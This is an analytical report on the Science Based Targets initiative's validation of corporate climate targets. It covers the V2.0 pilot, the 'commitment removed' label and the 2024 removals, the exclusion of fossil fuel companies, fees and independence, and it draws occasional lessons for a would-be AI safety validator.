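Before finalizing V2.0, the SBTi tested the second draft with companies, which prepared targets from their own data and submitted them for mock validation between October and December 2025. The *Basis for Conclusions Report* reports a sample of 52 companies in 22 countries, while SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0 Pilot Testing Feedback Report* (2026) counts 64 participants and 50 completed submissions. Only seven of the 50 were in Category B, so the test revealed little about small firms.

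Some requirements failed because companies didn't have the data. The draft let them set scope 1 targets for buying more low-carbon fuel and transport instead of cutting tonnes of emissions, but no participant did. Most companies record energy by type of fuel, but these targets needed figures for each end use. The SBTi removed the option. It also removed low-carbon energy targets for scope 3, which participants had found impractical.

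Unclear wording caused other problems. The draft asked companies for a net-zero "ambition", which many took to mean a number. The final standard instead asks whether the company's highest governing body has approved the targets, which a reviewer can answer with a yes or no. Another new metric, "target ambition", measured the gap between a company's current performance and its target. It confused some companies and SBTi Services' own analysts. A validator can only discover this kind of problem by having its staff try out the criteria before they take effect.

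Hourly matching is harder to interpret. The draft would have required large electricity users to match a rising share of their consumption, hour by hour, with low-carbon generation, starting at 50% in 2030. Pilot companies reported difficulties where grids are fragmented, and more than two thirds of those who commented on the proposal in the public consultation had concerns, most often about missing tools and their cost. The SBTi made the thresholds optional but still required large users to report their hourly share. NewClimate Institute (2026) calls this a missed opportunity to clean up electricity grids sooner, though it welcomes the optional program as a clear way forward.

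The companies that tested the draft would also have to comply with it, so they had a reason to describe an expensive requirement as unworkable. Hourly matching raised questions of both cost and feasibility, and the pilot could not separate the two. A test that doesn't depend on the companies' opinions would help. Two reviewers would judge the same submissions independently, and the validator would count how often they disagree.

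### Pass or fail, or a grade

SBTi gives the same approval to a target that barely meets its criteria as to one that far exceeds them. Ellab, a Danish company, promised to cut its scope 1 and 2 emissions 79.6% between 2020 and 2030, nearly double the 42% minimum for that period. SBTi's validation report (2023) classifies the target as in line with 1.5°C, the same label Shein received for meeting the minimum exactly.

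That label began as a kind of grade, since the SBTi classified targets as in line with either 1.5°C or well below 2°C. But in July 2022, 1.5°C became the minimum for scopes 1 and 2, so every new near-term target received the higher grade and readers could no longer use the classification to compare them.

A pass-or-fail decision takes little work to make, is easy for customers to use and is fairly simple to defend, because the reviewer has only one line to apply. But it gives a company no reason to go beyond that line. The SBTi's experience with an optional program suggests that grades can help. The program recognizes companies that pay for climate action to address their ongoing emissions. An earlier draft offered one level for covering 1% of those emissions and another for covering 100%. More than half of the companies interested in the lower level said a middle one would persuade them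 to do more, so the SBTi added it. This is weak evidence, because the companies were answering a survey and had not yet spent any money.

A validator that awards grades also has to define and defend more cutoffs. For the same program, the SBTi had proposed to admit only companies that had delivered 90% on all their validated targets. It dropped the figure because a single benchmark was hard to apply to so many kinds of target. It now asks for "substantial progress", which leaves more to the reviewer's judgment. Some pilot participants worried that complicated claims would confuse the public.

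It seems better to keep the pass-or-fail decision and publish how far each target exceeds the minimum. SBTi Services already writes a report on each company's results, and publishing even a shortened version would let readers distinguish Ellab's target from Shein's without anyone grading them. Companies might object to disclosing details of their structure and suppliers, but the validator could remove those. The case for publication would be stronger in AI, where there would be few enough reports for an interested reader to read them all.

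## Dealing with companies that miss their deadlines

SBTi Services can review only the targets that companies submit, and some companies promise targets but never submit them. Larch could have begun with an optional commitment, a public promise to submit targets for validation within 24 months. The SBTi would have immediately listed Larch on the Target Dashboard, beside companies with approved targets, before anyone had assessed its figures. ESG Dive reports that companies with a commitment but no target made up 21% of the SBTi's list at the end of 2025, down from 30% a year earlier.

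### From silent removal to a public label

The SBTi's *Protocol to manage expired commitments* (2018) was its first document to set out what happens when a company misses the 24-month deadline. Staff sent reminders as the deadline approached. A company that had submitted nothing could get up to six more months, and one whose targets had failed the review up to twelve. The SBTi could also waive the limit for a company that showed good faith. If a company did not take up an extension within 30 days, the SBTi removed it from the website, but promised not to announce the removal or apply any penalty. A second version in April 2020 gave nearly every company an automatic extra year.

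SBTi's *Commitment Compliance Policy* (2022) ended case-by-case deadline extensions. From 31 January 2023, a company that withdrew its commitment or missed its deadline stayed on the dashboard with the label "commitment removed". Companies that were already late had until 31 July 2023 to submit targets. A company that asked before 31 January could still withdraw under the old rules, without the label. It lost the right to make a new commitment but could submit targets directly at any time.

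By 7 August 2023 the SBTi had labeled 121 companies for missing their deadlines, including Amazon, Panera Bread and the pork producer Smithfield Foods, according to Rives (2023) of S&P Global. Smithfield said new SBTi requirements for farming and forestry emissions, published in September 2022, made the deadline impossible to meet. Amazon also complained about new rules. The edie article *Why are businesses struggling to verify their science-based net-zero targets?* explains that many companies in these sectors had made their promises more than two years before the land-use guidance appeared, so the complaints had some merit. But the SBTi had told companies that they could set targets using draft accounting guidance and keep those targets for the usual cycle if the final text changed.

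### The March 2024 removals

The largest round came out of the Business Ambition for 1.5°C campaign, which signed up 1,045 companies between June 2019 and October 2021, partly to show corporate support before the UN climate summit in Glasgow. Some promised only near-term targets, while others also promised a long-term net-zero target. The SBTi did not publish its standard for net-zero targets until October 2021, as the campaign closed, so it set those companies a deadline of 31 January 2024.

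On 7 March 2024, SBTi extended its "commitment removed" label to net-zero commitments. According to its *Final campaign evaluation report published, including commitments removed* (2024), 239 companies had their net-zero commitments removed. RECCESSARY's *Hundreds of firms drop SBTi net-zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges* lists Microsoft, Unilever, Walmart and Procter & Gamble among them. About 60% of the 239 already had near-term targets, so most of the newly labelled companies had done part of what they promised.

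Other accounts, such as *1.5°C Targets* (Berruti, Hatch and Leitheiser, 2024), written for the sustainable business organization BSR, give the number as 284. That figure comes from SBTi's *Business Ambition for 1.5°C Campaign* (2024) and combines 235 companies that had committed to net zero with 49 that had committed only to near-term targets. The difference between 235 and 239 may exist because the SBTi updated one figure and not the other. A footnote mentions a few companies outside the campaign that would lose commitments on the same day, and these could account for the other four. But the same document counts 590 campaign companies with net-zero commitments, of which 351 had set a target or were in validation, and that leaves 239 within the campaign alone.

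The SBTi reports that 818 of the 971 campaign companies it analyzed (84%) set a target or were in validation, and that 284 (29%) had commitments removed. These add up to 1,102, so at least 131 companies must count as both a success and a removal. They are presumably companies like Microsoft, which kept a near-term target and lost a net-zero commitment. The SBTi also left about 75 companies out of the analysis, including some that had withdrawn silently during the grace period, so the true share of broken promises was probably a little higher than 29%.

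### The reasons companies gave

News coverage mostly blamed scope 3, as in edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net-zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges*. The evidence was a survey in which 54% of respondents named scope 3 as a barrier to setting a net-zero target. But the SBTi had sent that survey to everyone in the campaign, and 84% of those who replied had some kind of target. The two groups are easy to confuse because the survey happened to get 239 replies, the same as the number of net-zero removals.

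The SBTi separately asked companies that had missed the deadline why they had done so, and 62 answered. Their reasons were different.

| Reason | Campaign participants surveyed | Companies that missed the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 3 too great a challenge | 54% | 21% |
| Not certain the target was achievable | 35% | 24% |
| Net-zero standard not yet published | 27% | 32% |
| No pathway for the company's sector | 23% | 18% |
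| Staff turnover | 9% | 19% |

One question asked about barriers in general and the other about missing the deadline. Even so, the late companies' most common reason was that they had promised to meet a standard that did not yet exist. This is a weak excuse for lateness, because the SBTi started their 24 months only when it began validating against the standard, but it helps explain why they made a promise they could not keep. Some companies lost track of the commitment when staff left, and at least one updated its near-term target without realizing that its net-zero commitment was about to expire.

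Microsoft responded publicly in *On Science Based Targets Initiative's removal of net zero commitment*. It said that the removal "in no way impacts" the goals it set in 2020, which include becoming carbon negative by 2030, and that it still had a validated near-term target. The company did not explain why it had failed to submit a net-zero target.

Of the 62 late companies that answered the SBTi, 92% said they still intended to submit. About a year later Trellis, a US sustainability media group, found that only 17 of the 239 companies (7%) had validated net-zero targets, according to RECCESSARY's *Investigation finds SBTi no longer leading choice*. Some of the rest may have been in validation, and the 62 that answered were probably keener to submit than those that didn't. Trellis contacted ten of the companies and got useful answers from three. Unilever said it still aimed for net zero by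 2039, and Carrefour had obtained approval from another scheme. Several large companies, including Microsoft and Walmart, were waiting to see how the SBTi would revise its standard.

### What researchers know about the label

The SBTi published no archive of its dashboard, so when it silently removed companies, researchers lost the evidence they needed to study broken promises. In *A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets* (2025), the accounting researcher Thomas Kaspereit rebuilt the record from 1,379 copies of the web page saved by the Internet Archive. He matched the names to a financial database and obtained a monthly history of 8,298 companies from September 2015 to September 2024. A researcher who relied on a single later copy of the dashboard could miss up to a quarter of the companies listed in an earlier month. Studies based on such copies compare only the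 companies that stayed, which may make commitments look more reliable than they were.

The SBTi has said that most companies that commit go on to set targets. In Kaspereit's data, the number of companies with approved near-term targets was slightly less than half the number that had ever joined, and for long-term targets it was about a third. Some of the companies without approved targets still had time to get them, so these shares understate the eventual success rate, but they are still low enough to be a concern.

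In the dataset, the number of companies that had silently disappeared rose only from 68 to 79 when the chance to leave quietly ended in early 2023. By the end of that year, 114 had the near-term label, so most of them had passed up that chance. Kaspereit suggests that their managers may have expected to submit in time or may not have read the policy, but has no data on motives. They may also not have minded the label. The number of companies joining leveled off between July and November 2023, perhaps because the label deterred careless promises, or only because the SBTi paused additions while it changed its system.

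By September 2024, companies with a combined market value of $6.7 trillion had received the label, about 12% of the value of all listed companies that had ever joined. They made up a considerably smaller share by number, so the label went disproportionately to large firms. Kaspereit suggests that smaller firms may more often submit targets without committing first.

Nobody seems to have measured whether investors punish a company for the label, and none of the 20 empirical studies that Kaspereit reviewed did. Several tested the effect of joining the SBTi instead, with mixed results. A study of S&P 500 share prices from 2010 to 2023 found little evidence that SBTi validation raises them, while another, which compared 757 participating companies with 748 others, found a premium. If investors hardly reward an approval, they probably don't react much to a missing one, though this is an inference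 from studies of a different event.

The evidence on reputational harm is anecdotal. Journalists used the list to pick companies to question. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, approached three companies that had left or lost their place, and all three sent written statements instead of giving interviews. One, Kiwi Property, said it had considered setting targets but never did, and that it could find no record of why. Bad publicity like this does a company some harm, but nobody has measured how much.

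### The status categories of September 2026

On 24 September 2026 the SBTi replaced the Commitment Compliance Policy with a new set of statuses. SBTi's *Ten things companies need to know about the updated Mandatory Five-Year Review* (2026) lists three categories:

- Commitment to Set Targets, for a company that has promised targets and still has time;
- Commitment Removed, for one that withdrew its promise or let it expire;
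- Validated Targets, for one with approved targets.

More detailed statuses within each category show where a company stands in the cycle. The SBTi also publishes each commitment's deadline and the reason for any extension or removal, so a reader can in principle tell a company that quit from one that ran late. This addresses the fair complaint that the 2023 label did not distinguish the two. The details still need work, since in November 2026 many dashboard entries showed "Validated Targets" for the company but "Other" for each of its approved targets.

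The SBTi had planned gentler wording for companies that are no longer active. In July 2025, *Forging the Next Chapter*, by the SBTi's head of validation (Smith, 2025), described two groups for them, "Previous Commitment" and "Previous Targets", due to start that December. The SBTi postponed the change by nine months and kept "Commitment Removed".

Under the new system, an approved target can also lose its standing. Every five years a company must check its targets against current criteria and, if they fall short, submit new ones within 12 months. If it doesn't, the SBTi changes the target's status. A company waiting for a new standard can ask for up to 18 more months, and Smith says SBTi Services decides these requests case by case. So the SBTi now allows discretion over review deadlines, although it abolished discretion for commitments in 2023. With the longest extension, targets published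 in March 2021 could stay on the dashboard without an update until September 2028.

### Lapsed promises, withdrawn targets and missed targets

"Commitment Removed" is easy to misread as a verdict on emissions, so it helps to separate three things that could go wrong at Larch.

Larch could promise to submit targets and then send nothing for 24 months. The label exists for lapsed promises like this one. The SBTi would not know whether Larch's emissions were rising or falling, because it would have received no figures.

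Larch could have its targets approved and later give them up. Südostschweiz's *Ems-Chemie und weitere Schweizer Firmen geben wissenschaftliche Klimaziele auf* (2026) reports that the chemicals company Ems-Chemie and the reinsurer Swiss Re have left the SBTi. A withdrawn target deserves more attention than a lapsed promise because the company is abandoning a specific number that an outsider had checked.

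Larch could also keep its target but miss it, emitting 800 tonnes in 2030 instead of the promised 580. This failure matters most of the three for the climate, but the dashboard has no field for it. The five-year review doesn't cover it either, since SBTi (2025) describes that review as "not a review of progress made".

A company can also avoid missing a target by changing it before the deadline. In *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines*, Salvador (2026) reports that 83% of companies that had announced an emissions target revised it before the target year, based on a Harvard database of public company documents from 2000 to 2024. Some of those revisions may have made the target stricter. Outsiders can tell only by comparing the old wording with the new, and Net Zero Tracker's *Intent to integrity* argues that a lack of transparency makes important changes hard to detect.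 A validator can help with little effort by keeping every earlier version public.

### Whether a label is a sanction

In its *Statement on the end of the Commitment Compliance Policy grace period* (2023), the SBTi called the policy a "major disincentive" to empty promises. It also said that it shows companies' statuses for transparency and that a removal is "by no means the end of the story".

The companies' own behavior supports the view that the label is a sanction. Some were frustrated enough to ask for an exemption, which they would hardly have done if the label did them no harm. The trade press wrote of naming and shaming, and Kaspereit thinks a company labeled while its targets were still under review might sue for damage to its reputation. The SBTi offers thin evidence for its belief that the deadline worked. It cites the 9% of committed companies that submitted their targets in the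 last three months, but an even flow of submissions since the campaign began would have put about 5% in those months, and an even flow over the final 24 months would have put 12.5% there.

The opposite view rests mainly on what happened after March 2024. Some of the world's largest companies received the label together, which probably made it less embarrassing for each of them. A year later, 222 of the 239 still had no validated net-zero target, although a company can remove the label at any time by getting a target approved. Only companies that made a commitment can receive the label. Microsoft has a validated near-term target and the label, while a competitor that never approached the SBTi has neither. A cautious company can avoid the risk by making no commitment until its targets are ready, which is good if it still submits them and bad if it never starts work on them.

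The label looks like a weak sanction but a useful correction to the public record. Before 2023, a company could get credit for a promise and then break it without any public record of the failure. The label ended that, which is worthwhile even if it never changes a large company's decisions. It probably has the most influence on companies whose customers check the dashboard, and those companies are seldom as large as Walmart.

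The label is also easy to apply because it depends only on whether 24 months have passed. Most AI safety thresholds have no date, so an outside body could not label a company late until someone had decided that its model had crossed a threshold. An AI validator that wanted an equally simple rule could set deadlines for other promises, such as publishing a definition of each threshold or submitting it for review.

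## Deciding which sectors cannot be validated

The SBTi does not accept commitments from oil, gas and coal producers, however ambitious, because it has no agreed method for judging their targets. It began writing a method for oil and gas in November 2019 and has stopped work on it twice. Because the SBTi doesn't accept these producers' commitments, they cannot miss its deadline.

### Whom the fossil fuel policy excludes

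The SBTi published its current policy on fossil fuel companies on 7 March 2022. According to SBTi's *Oil and Gas*, the policy excludes every company with "any level of direct involvement" in exploring for, extracting or producing fossil fuels, whatever share of its revenue comes from them. It also excludes refiners, gas distributors, fuel retailers and the contractors that drill and service wells. V2.0 of the Corporate Net-Zero Standard keeps the rule until the SBTi finishes a method for the sector.

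Four kinds of company can still join:

- those that earn less than 50% of their revenue from selling, transporting or distributing fossil fuels, or from supplying equipment or services to fossil fuel companies;
- those that earn less than 5% from assets such as a commercial coal mine;
- electric utilities that mine coal for their own power stations;
- subsidiaries of fossil fuel companies, if the subsidiary is not a fossil fuel company itself.

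The 5% exception seems inconsistent with "any level", and a company can cross the 50% line for reasons unrelated to the climate. Suppose a chain of filling stations earns €480 million from fuel and €520 million from its shops. Fuel is 48% of its revenue, so it can join. If fuel prices rise 10% while fuel volumes and shop revenue stay the same, the share becomes 50.4% and the chain can no longer join.

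The SBTi judges subsidiaries case by case. It rejects any that a parent set up solely to obtain a target for part of the group's emissions. If it approves a subsidiary of an excluded parent, it adds a footnote to the target saying so.

The policy led the SBTi to remove 16 companies from its dashboard. Only one, the Russian company Tatneft, seems to have been mainly an oil producer. Most of the others served or supplied the industry, including the oilfield contractors Halliburton and Schlumberger and the gas pipeline operators Snam and Enagás. Targets the SBTi approved before the policy stay valid for five years from approval, so the last of them should lapse by March 2027. In *Science Based Targets Initiative Rethinking Approach to Fossil Fuels*, the law firm Vinson & Elkins called the policy an important departure from past practice that might ease concerns about greenwashing.

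### Why the ordinary method does not fit an oil producer

Oil and gas accounted for about 55% of the world's energy-related emissions in 2022, according to SBTi's research report *Pathways and Metrics for the Net-Zero Transition* (2026). About 30% of the sector's emissions come from producing, processing and transporting the fuel, and the other 70% come from customers burning it. Larch can cut its scope 3 emissions by buying aluminum from a cleaner smelter and still sell as many bicycles, but an oil company has to sell less oil and gas unless someone captures the carbon. A scope 3 target for an oil company is therefore close to a limit on its production, and letting an outsider judge that target gives the outsider much more control over the business.

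How tight that limit should be depends on the scenario. In most scenarios the SBTi examined, oil and gas supply falls by 50 to 75% by 2050. In the International Energy Agency's 2023 net-zero scenario, production of both fuels falls by about 75%, and the agency concluded that existing projects could meet the remaining demand without new ones that take many years to develop. Other scenarios keep oil production above half its 2020 level, largely because they assume the world will remove a lot of carbon dioxide from the air.

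There is strong scientific support for a large fall in total production, and good though less uniform support for a ban on new fields. The science does not settle which company's fields should close. A producer could argue that its new field is cheap to run and would displace a costlier one elsewhere. One method the SBTi considered early on, from the think tank Carbon Tracker, follows roughly this reasoning. It assumes that the cheapest projects will meet whatever demand the climate goal allows, and allocates production to companies on that basis.

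### Drafting the oil and gas standard, 2019 to 2024

The SBTi started with a working group of about 20 organizations, including Shell, bp, Total, Eni and Repsol as well as Carbon Tracker and WWF. It published draft guidance in August 2020, received 54 responses, and paused the project in April 2021. SBTi's *Oil and Gas Project Interim Report* (2022) attributes the pause to the pandemic's strain on resources and the priority given to other work, above all the first Corporate Net-Zero Standard. The SBTi's current web page also cites the "diversity of views" on the draft.

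Work resumed in 2022, when the consultancy Mott MacDonald convened nine experts to review the draft. Mott MacDonald's *Oil and Gas Project* (2023) records that five of the nine wanted other criteria added to the numerical targets. Several favored a criterion against new fossil fuel extraction capacity, which they thought would be simpler than Carbon Tracker's method and at least as effective. One dissenting view was that new capacity might be acceptable if it made production more efficient without adding to supply. Some members wanted any such criterion to be voluntary. The condition Shell later objected to was therefore under discussion two years before Shell left.

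The SBTi convened a new, larger advisory group in early 2024. Its web page now names 33 members, who already disagreed about a great deal when they joined. Members came from Petronas, Sasol and the refiner Neste, and from the campaign groups Oil Change International and Reclaim Finance. One came from Milieudefensie, the Dutch environmental group that had taken Shell to court over its emissions. Another worked for Worley, an engineering company that the SBTi had removed from its dashboard in 2022.

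Under its *Oil and Gas Standard Development Terms of Reference* (2025), the SBTi consulted these advisers and recorded their disagreements, but they had no vote. The Technical Council approved drafts and the Board of Trustees adopted the final text. The same document lists low industry take-up as a risk, and proposes to reduce it partly by including industry representatives among the advisers.

### The condition on new fields and the three departures

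The dispute became public on 22 July 2025, when the Financial Times reported on documents it had seen. Business Recorder's *Global oil and gas emissions standard put on pause*, which carries Reuters' account, reports that the central condition would have required a company to stop developing new oil and gas fields once it submitted a climate plan, or from the end of 2027 if that came sooner. Erpecnews Live's *Shell and other oil majors exit global climate target* reports that the draft also required large cuts in existing production.

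By then Shell, Norway's Aker BP and Canada's Enbridge had left the advisory group. White (2025) reported their reasons in *Energy Firms Retreat From Global Net Zero Standard Setter*, a Bloomberg article. Shell, which had withdrawn in October 2024, said the draft did not reflect the industry's view "in any substantive way" and that companies needed enough flexibility to reach net zero by 2050. Aker BP said its ability to influence the outcome was "limited". Enbridge said the draft ignored its feedback and that a lasting path to net zero had to take account of energy security.

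The complaint about influence is accurate, but the terms of reference gave no adviser a vote from the start, including the campaigners. Shell's complaint is harder to assess, because a draft can leave out an industry's view through carelessness or because the view is incompatible with the goal. Nobody outside the group has seen enough of the exchanges to know which happened. The companies' demand for flexibility was in any case more than a technical comment, since a firm that intends to open new fields cannot accept a rule against them, however it is worded.

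The SBTi had paused the project in April 2025, three months before the story appeared. It told the Financial Times that there was "no basis in reality" for linking the pause to the departures, and that the "sole reason" was the amount of work the standard still needed.

The timing fits the SBTi's account fairly well. In December 2024, two months after Shell withdrew, the SBTi was still updating the project's timeline while rewriting its main standard and finishing another for financial institutions. White notes that funding from the Bezos Earth Fund had ended that year. But the SBTi also writes on its web page that the decision took into account "technical viability and market readiness". It does not define market readiness, though oil companies' refusal to use a standard would be an obvious sign that the market was not ready. Most likely both accounts are partly right, and the SBTi, short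 of staff, postponed the standard that the fewest companies were going to use.

The SBTi kept its objection to new fields. Under its July 2025 standard for financial institutions, an oil and gas company counts as being in transition only if it has stopped expanding. According to White, the SBTi set 2030 as the "absolute cutoff" for financing companies engaged in new oil and gas production, a later date than it had first proposed. A bank with validated targets would therefore have to hold Shell to a condition much like the one Shell had refused.

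Work on the oil and gas standard should resume in early 2027 with a new review of its scope, more than seven years after the project began.

### Refusing, approving provisionally or setting an unacceptable bar

A validator that has no method for a sector can turn its companies away until it has one. It can approve their targets provisionally under the rules it already has. Or it can publish the rule it thinks the evidence supports and accept that nobody will apply. The SBTi drafted a rule of the third kind, then paused, which in effect meant turning companies away.

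The SBTi protected the meaning of its approval by refusing to validate oil and gas companies' targets. TPI Centre (2026), part of the London School of Economics, assessed 16 oil and gas companies and found that 13 had targets to reach net zero in scopes 1 and 2 by 2050. In its announcement, *Oil and gas companies set to increase production and ignore climate commitments* (2026), the center said that major companies planned to raise production and that none planned to diversify at the scale needed. A validator that approved the net-zero targets would have endorsed commitments covering less than a third of the companies' emissions while the companies were increasing the rest.

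The drawback is that nobody with the SBTi's standing judges the sector. Shell told reporters that "in the absence of an industry-wide standard" it had used 1.5°C scenarios prepared for the UN's climate panel to set its targets, and that it believed this showed they were in line with the Paris Agreement. Shell therefore assesses itself, much as OpenAI does, and there is some reason to doubt that it does so strictly. In the SBTi's 2026 comparison, Shell's Sky 2050 scenario has carbon dioxide emissions of about 700 billion tonnes from 2020 onwards, compared with 500 billion in the SBTi's budget. That scenario is not one of those Shell cited to reporters. Refusing to validate the sector also treats a pipeline company that wants to change the same as a producer that doesn't.

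The loss is smaller than the sector's 55% share suggests, because two companies can count the same tonne of emissions. The diesel that Larch burns in its vans is scope 3 for the oil company and scope 1 for Larch, so Larch's target still covers it. The SBTi relies on this argument when it says its other standards address demand and finance. The argument works for fuel that companies burn but not for fuel that motorists burn, because motorists have no validated targets.

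Provisional approval would have given the public a base year, a set of figures and a date, which is more than refusal provides. The SBTi did something similar when it let farming and forestry companies set targets under draft accounting guidance. But those companies disagreed with the SBTi mostly about measurement, while the oil companies disagree about whether their main business can grow. A company with provisional approval would also have a reason to prevent the final method from being completed. The available rules were also weak. An earlier draft of V2.0 offered companies that sell fossil fuels two revenue-based ways to set targets, and NewClimate Institute (2025) found both "very generic" and not necessarily in line with what particular fuels, such as coal, require. If a validator approves a target provisionally, it should use a different name from its normal approval, state which emissions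 the target leaves out, and set an expiry date that it cannot extend.

The high bar has the most support in the SBTi's own research. Its 2026 report assesses six business models, classing continued production of fossil fuels for energy as "not aligned" with net zero and only diversification out of fossil fuels as fully aligned. The other four depend on conditions, such as carbon capture working at scale. The report also suggests "red lines" that would hold whatever one assumes about demand, possibly including one against expanding supply. Such a rule is easy to check, because a company either approves a new field or doesn't.

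Its weakness is that a voluntary body has no power over companies that stay away. The SBTi assumes that a practice spreads on its own once about 20% of a sector's companies adopt it, and a standard that no producer signs cannot reach that share. The three departures suggest that few large producers would have accepted a ban on new fields, though three companies are a small sample and others stayed in the group.

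However, a published standard can be useful even if no company applies for validation. Banks could use it to decide whom to lend to, and researchers could measure every company against it from public documents, as TPI Centre does with its own benchmarks. The strongest criticism of the SBTi's choice is that it could have refused validation and still published its draft condition for comment, which would have obliged the companies to argue against it in public. Instead, the public learned of the condition from a newspaper. The SBTi's February 2026 research report partly makes up for this, but it contains no criteria that anyone could apply.

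A validator for frontier AI would lose much more than a climate validator does by refusing to assess the riskiest companies, because those are nearly all the companies it would exist to judge.

The SBTi concluded in its 2026 report that one standard for all oil and gas activities might not work, and that separate rules for narrower groups of companies could come first. Pipeline operators and service contractors, which made up much of the 2022 removals, could then get a method while the argument over new fields continues.

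## Paying for the validator and keeping it independent

The SBTi gives up only a small fee when it turns away an oil company. Its highest list price for reviewing an industrial company's near-term and net-zero targets together is $34,000. But fees from the companies under review matter a great deal in total, because they pay for the reviewers and help pay for the people who write the rules. Most of the SBTi's other money comes from foundations and one of its founding partners. In April 2024, the SBTi's own staff warned that lobbyists might be influencing its decisions.

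### Income from June 2023 to December 2024

The SBTi group received about $28.5 million and spent $12.8 million between June 2023, when the charity was incorporated, and December 2024, according to its *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024). These are its first accounts, and the Charity Commission's *Financial history* page for the SBTi listed no later ones as of May 2026.

| Source | Amount | Share of income |
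|---|---|---|
| Validation fees, July to December 2024 only | $7.0 million | 24.6% |
| One-off settlement from CDP, a founding partner | $10.3 million | 36.0% |
| Other core grants | $10.5 million | 36.8% |
| Grants for particular projects | $0.8 million | 2.6% |

SBTi's web page *How we are funded* combines the second and third rows and reports that 72.8% of the charity's income was core funding from foundations. That makes the SBTi look more like a philanthropic project than it is. CDP used to run part of the work, and until SBTi Services began trading on 1 July 2024, companies contracted with CDP and received their invoices from it, according to the SBTi's old terms for small companies. Some of the settlement may therefore have been validation fees originally, although the accounts describe it only as connected with activities that the partner used to host.

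The accounts list only two core donors, CDP and the IKEA Foundation, a charity linked to the furniture retailer. By subtraction, the IKEA Foundation seems to have given the whole $10.5 million, about four fifths of what the group spent. The Laudes Foundation and Climate Arc paid for projects, such as a method for insurers' climate targets.

The Bezos Earth Fund, set up by Amazon's founder, does not appear in the accounts, although the SBTi lists it as a past core funder and the news agency AFP still named it as a current one in April 2024. Its money may have gone to the founding partners, which bore most of the SBTi's costs before the charity took over. Anyone checking the accounts for donors with an interest in the rules would have missed the fund, which later attracted the most suspicion.

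Fees have probably become the largest source of income since then. At the late-2024 rate, they would bring in about $14 million a year, more than the group spent in the whole period. SBTi Services made a profit of $4.4 million on $7.0 million of fees, a margin of 63%. Some validation costs may be recorded elsewhere, since a German subsidiary employs staff for both bodies. But charging that subsidiary's entire $0.4 million loss to validation would still leave a margin of 57%.

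The SBTi says the fees are meant to recover the cost of running and improving the validation service. SBTi Services was a new company that needed reserves and was building an online portal, but 57% is well above cost recovery. It donates its taxable profits to the charity under Gift Aid, a UK tax relief, so no outside shareholder benefits. The charity lists its dependence on donors and on this Gift Aid among its main risks.

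### What a company pays

In April 2024 the standard price was $9,500 for either near-term or net-zero targets and $14,500 for both. Small companies paid $1,250 for each type of target. SBTi Services has since raised its prices and linked them to revenue. The table shows the combined price of both types of target, from the schedules that Japan's Ministry of the Environment reproduces.

| Company's yearly sales | April 2024 | Until 4 January 2026 | Since 5 January 2026 |
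|---|---|---|---|
| Under €250 million | $14,500 | $16,750 | $17,000 |
| €250 million to €1 billion | $14,500 | $16,750 | $20,000 |
| €1 billion to €10 billion | $14,500 | $21,750 | $27,000 |
| €10 billion or more | $14,500 | $21,750 | $34,000 |

(The middle schedule set its threshold at $1 billion, not €1 billion, so a few companies fall on the other side of it.) Larch, with sales of €60 million, would pay 17% more than in April 2024, while the largest companies pay more than twice what they did then. Small companies with sales under €5 million still pay $1,250 per type of target, and other small companies pay $2,000. Banks and other financial institutions pay the most, up to $49,800 for near-term targets alone. Under the 2024 terms, a company based in a developing country could ask for a waiver, but in January 2024 the revenue limit for one fell from $1 billion to $10 million.

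Larch pays when it submits its targets, before anyone reviews them, so SBTi Services keeps the fee even if it rejects them. Even a $34,000 fee would have been less than half a percent of the fees from those six months, so SBTi Services can reject a very large company with little effect on its income.

A validator funded by application fees depends on how many companies apply. If word spread that half of all applicants failed, fewer would apply, and its income would fall. The validator has little reason to favor Larch over another bicycle maker, but some reason to make the process easy for all applicants.

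### Two bodies that share their income

The split between the charity and SBTi Services deals with part of this problem. SBTi Services reviews Larch's targets but cannot rewrite the rules to suit Larch, and the charity's rule-writers do not negotiate with paying customers. Yet the charity depends on the subsidiary's profits. During the accounting period it also paid $2.0 million of staff and other costs on the subsidiary's behalf.

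A charity in this position earns more when more companies adopt its standards. The first main risk it lists is the challenge of "maintaining market presence", and one planned response is a task force to resolve whatever makes the standards difficult for companies to adopt. This is not improper, since a standard that nobody can follow does not reduce emissions. But the charity also decides how demanding the standards are, and moving the reviewers into a separate company leaves both that control and the financial interest in place.

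The SBTi's rules on conflicts of interest are stronger for decisions on individual targets than for standards. It states that income from companies "has no influence on decisions surrounding their targets", but this does not cover the drafting of the criteria that targets have to meet. When a company funds a project, the SBTi says that their agreement must leave all substantive decisions to the SBTi, and that it names corporate funders on the web page for the sector. These safeguards matter because past project funders include the steelmaker ArcelorMittal, the cement maker Lafarge Holcim and the food company Danone, all in sectors for which the SBTi has written special methods. A steelmaker may well be the only organization willing to pay for a method for steel, and disclosure at least lets readers know who funded it.

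The board has seven voting trustees. Three represent founding partners (the We Mean Business Coalition, WRI and WWF) and four are independent. CDP can appoint another but had left the seat vacant when the trustees signed the accounts in March 2025. A committee of trustees advises the others on managing conflicts of interest.

The SBTi lists Amazon as a past core funder, but Amazon was still among the companies labeled "commitment removed" in 2023. This is some evidence that funding the SBTi did not protect companies from unfavorable decisions.

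SBTi Services and its own Validation Council handle complaints and appeals, so these stay inside the group. This may be adequate when a company thinks it was wrongly rejected, because the company knows its own evidence and has a strong reason to complain. When SBTi Services wrongly approves a target, nobody has both the evidence and a reason to complain. A campaign group can allege an error but cannot see the confidential submission. Random audits can find wrongful approvals without a complaint. SBTi Services could publish, at very little cost, how many audits it carries out each year and how often they reverse a decision.

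### Selling readiness assessments

On 14 July 2026 SBTi Services began selling the Readiness Assessment Service to companies that already have validated targets. SBTi (2026) presents it as a way to learn how far a company's current targets fall short of V2.0. SBTi Services' *Readiness Assessment Service* lists prices of $4,200 for corporates and $500 for smaller firms, reduced to $3,000 and $400 for the first 50 buyers.

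If Larch bought the service, an analyst from the Validation Team would hold an hour-long call with it and give a preliminary view based on data from its last validation. The analyst would then work out whether Larch is in Category A or B, compare each of its targets with the new criteria, and check whether its inventory and assurance were good enough. Larch would receive a draft report, have a second call, and get the final report within four weeks of the start. The same team would later judge the targets Larch submitted.

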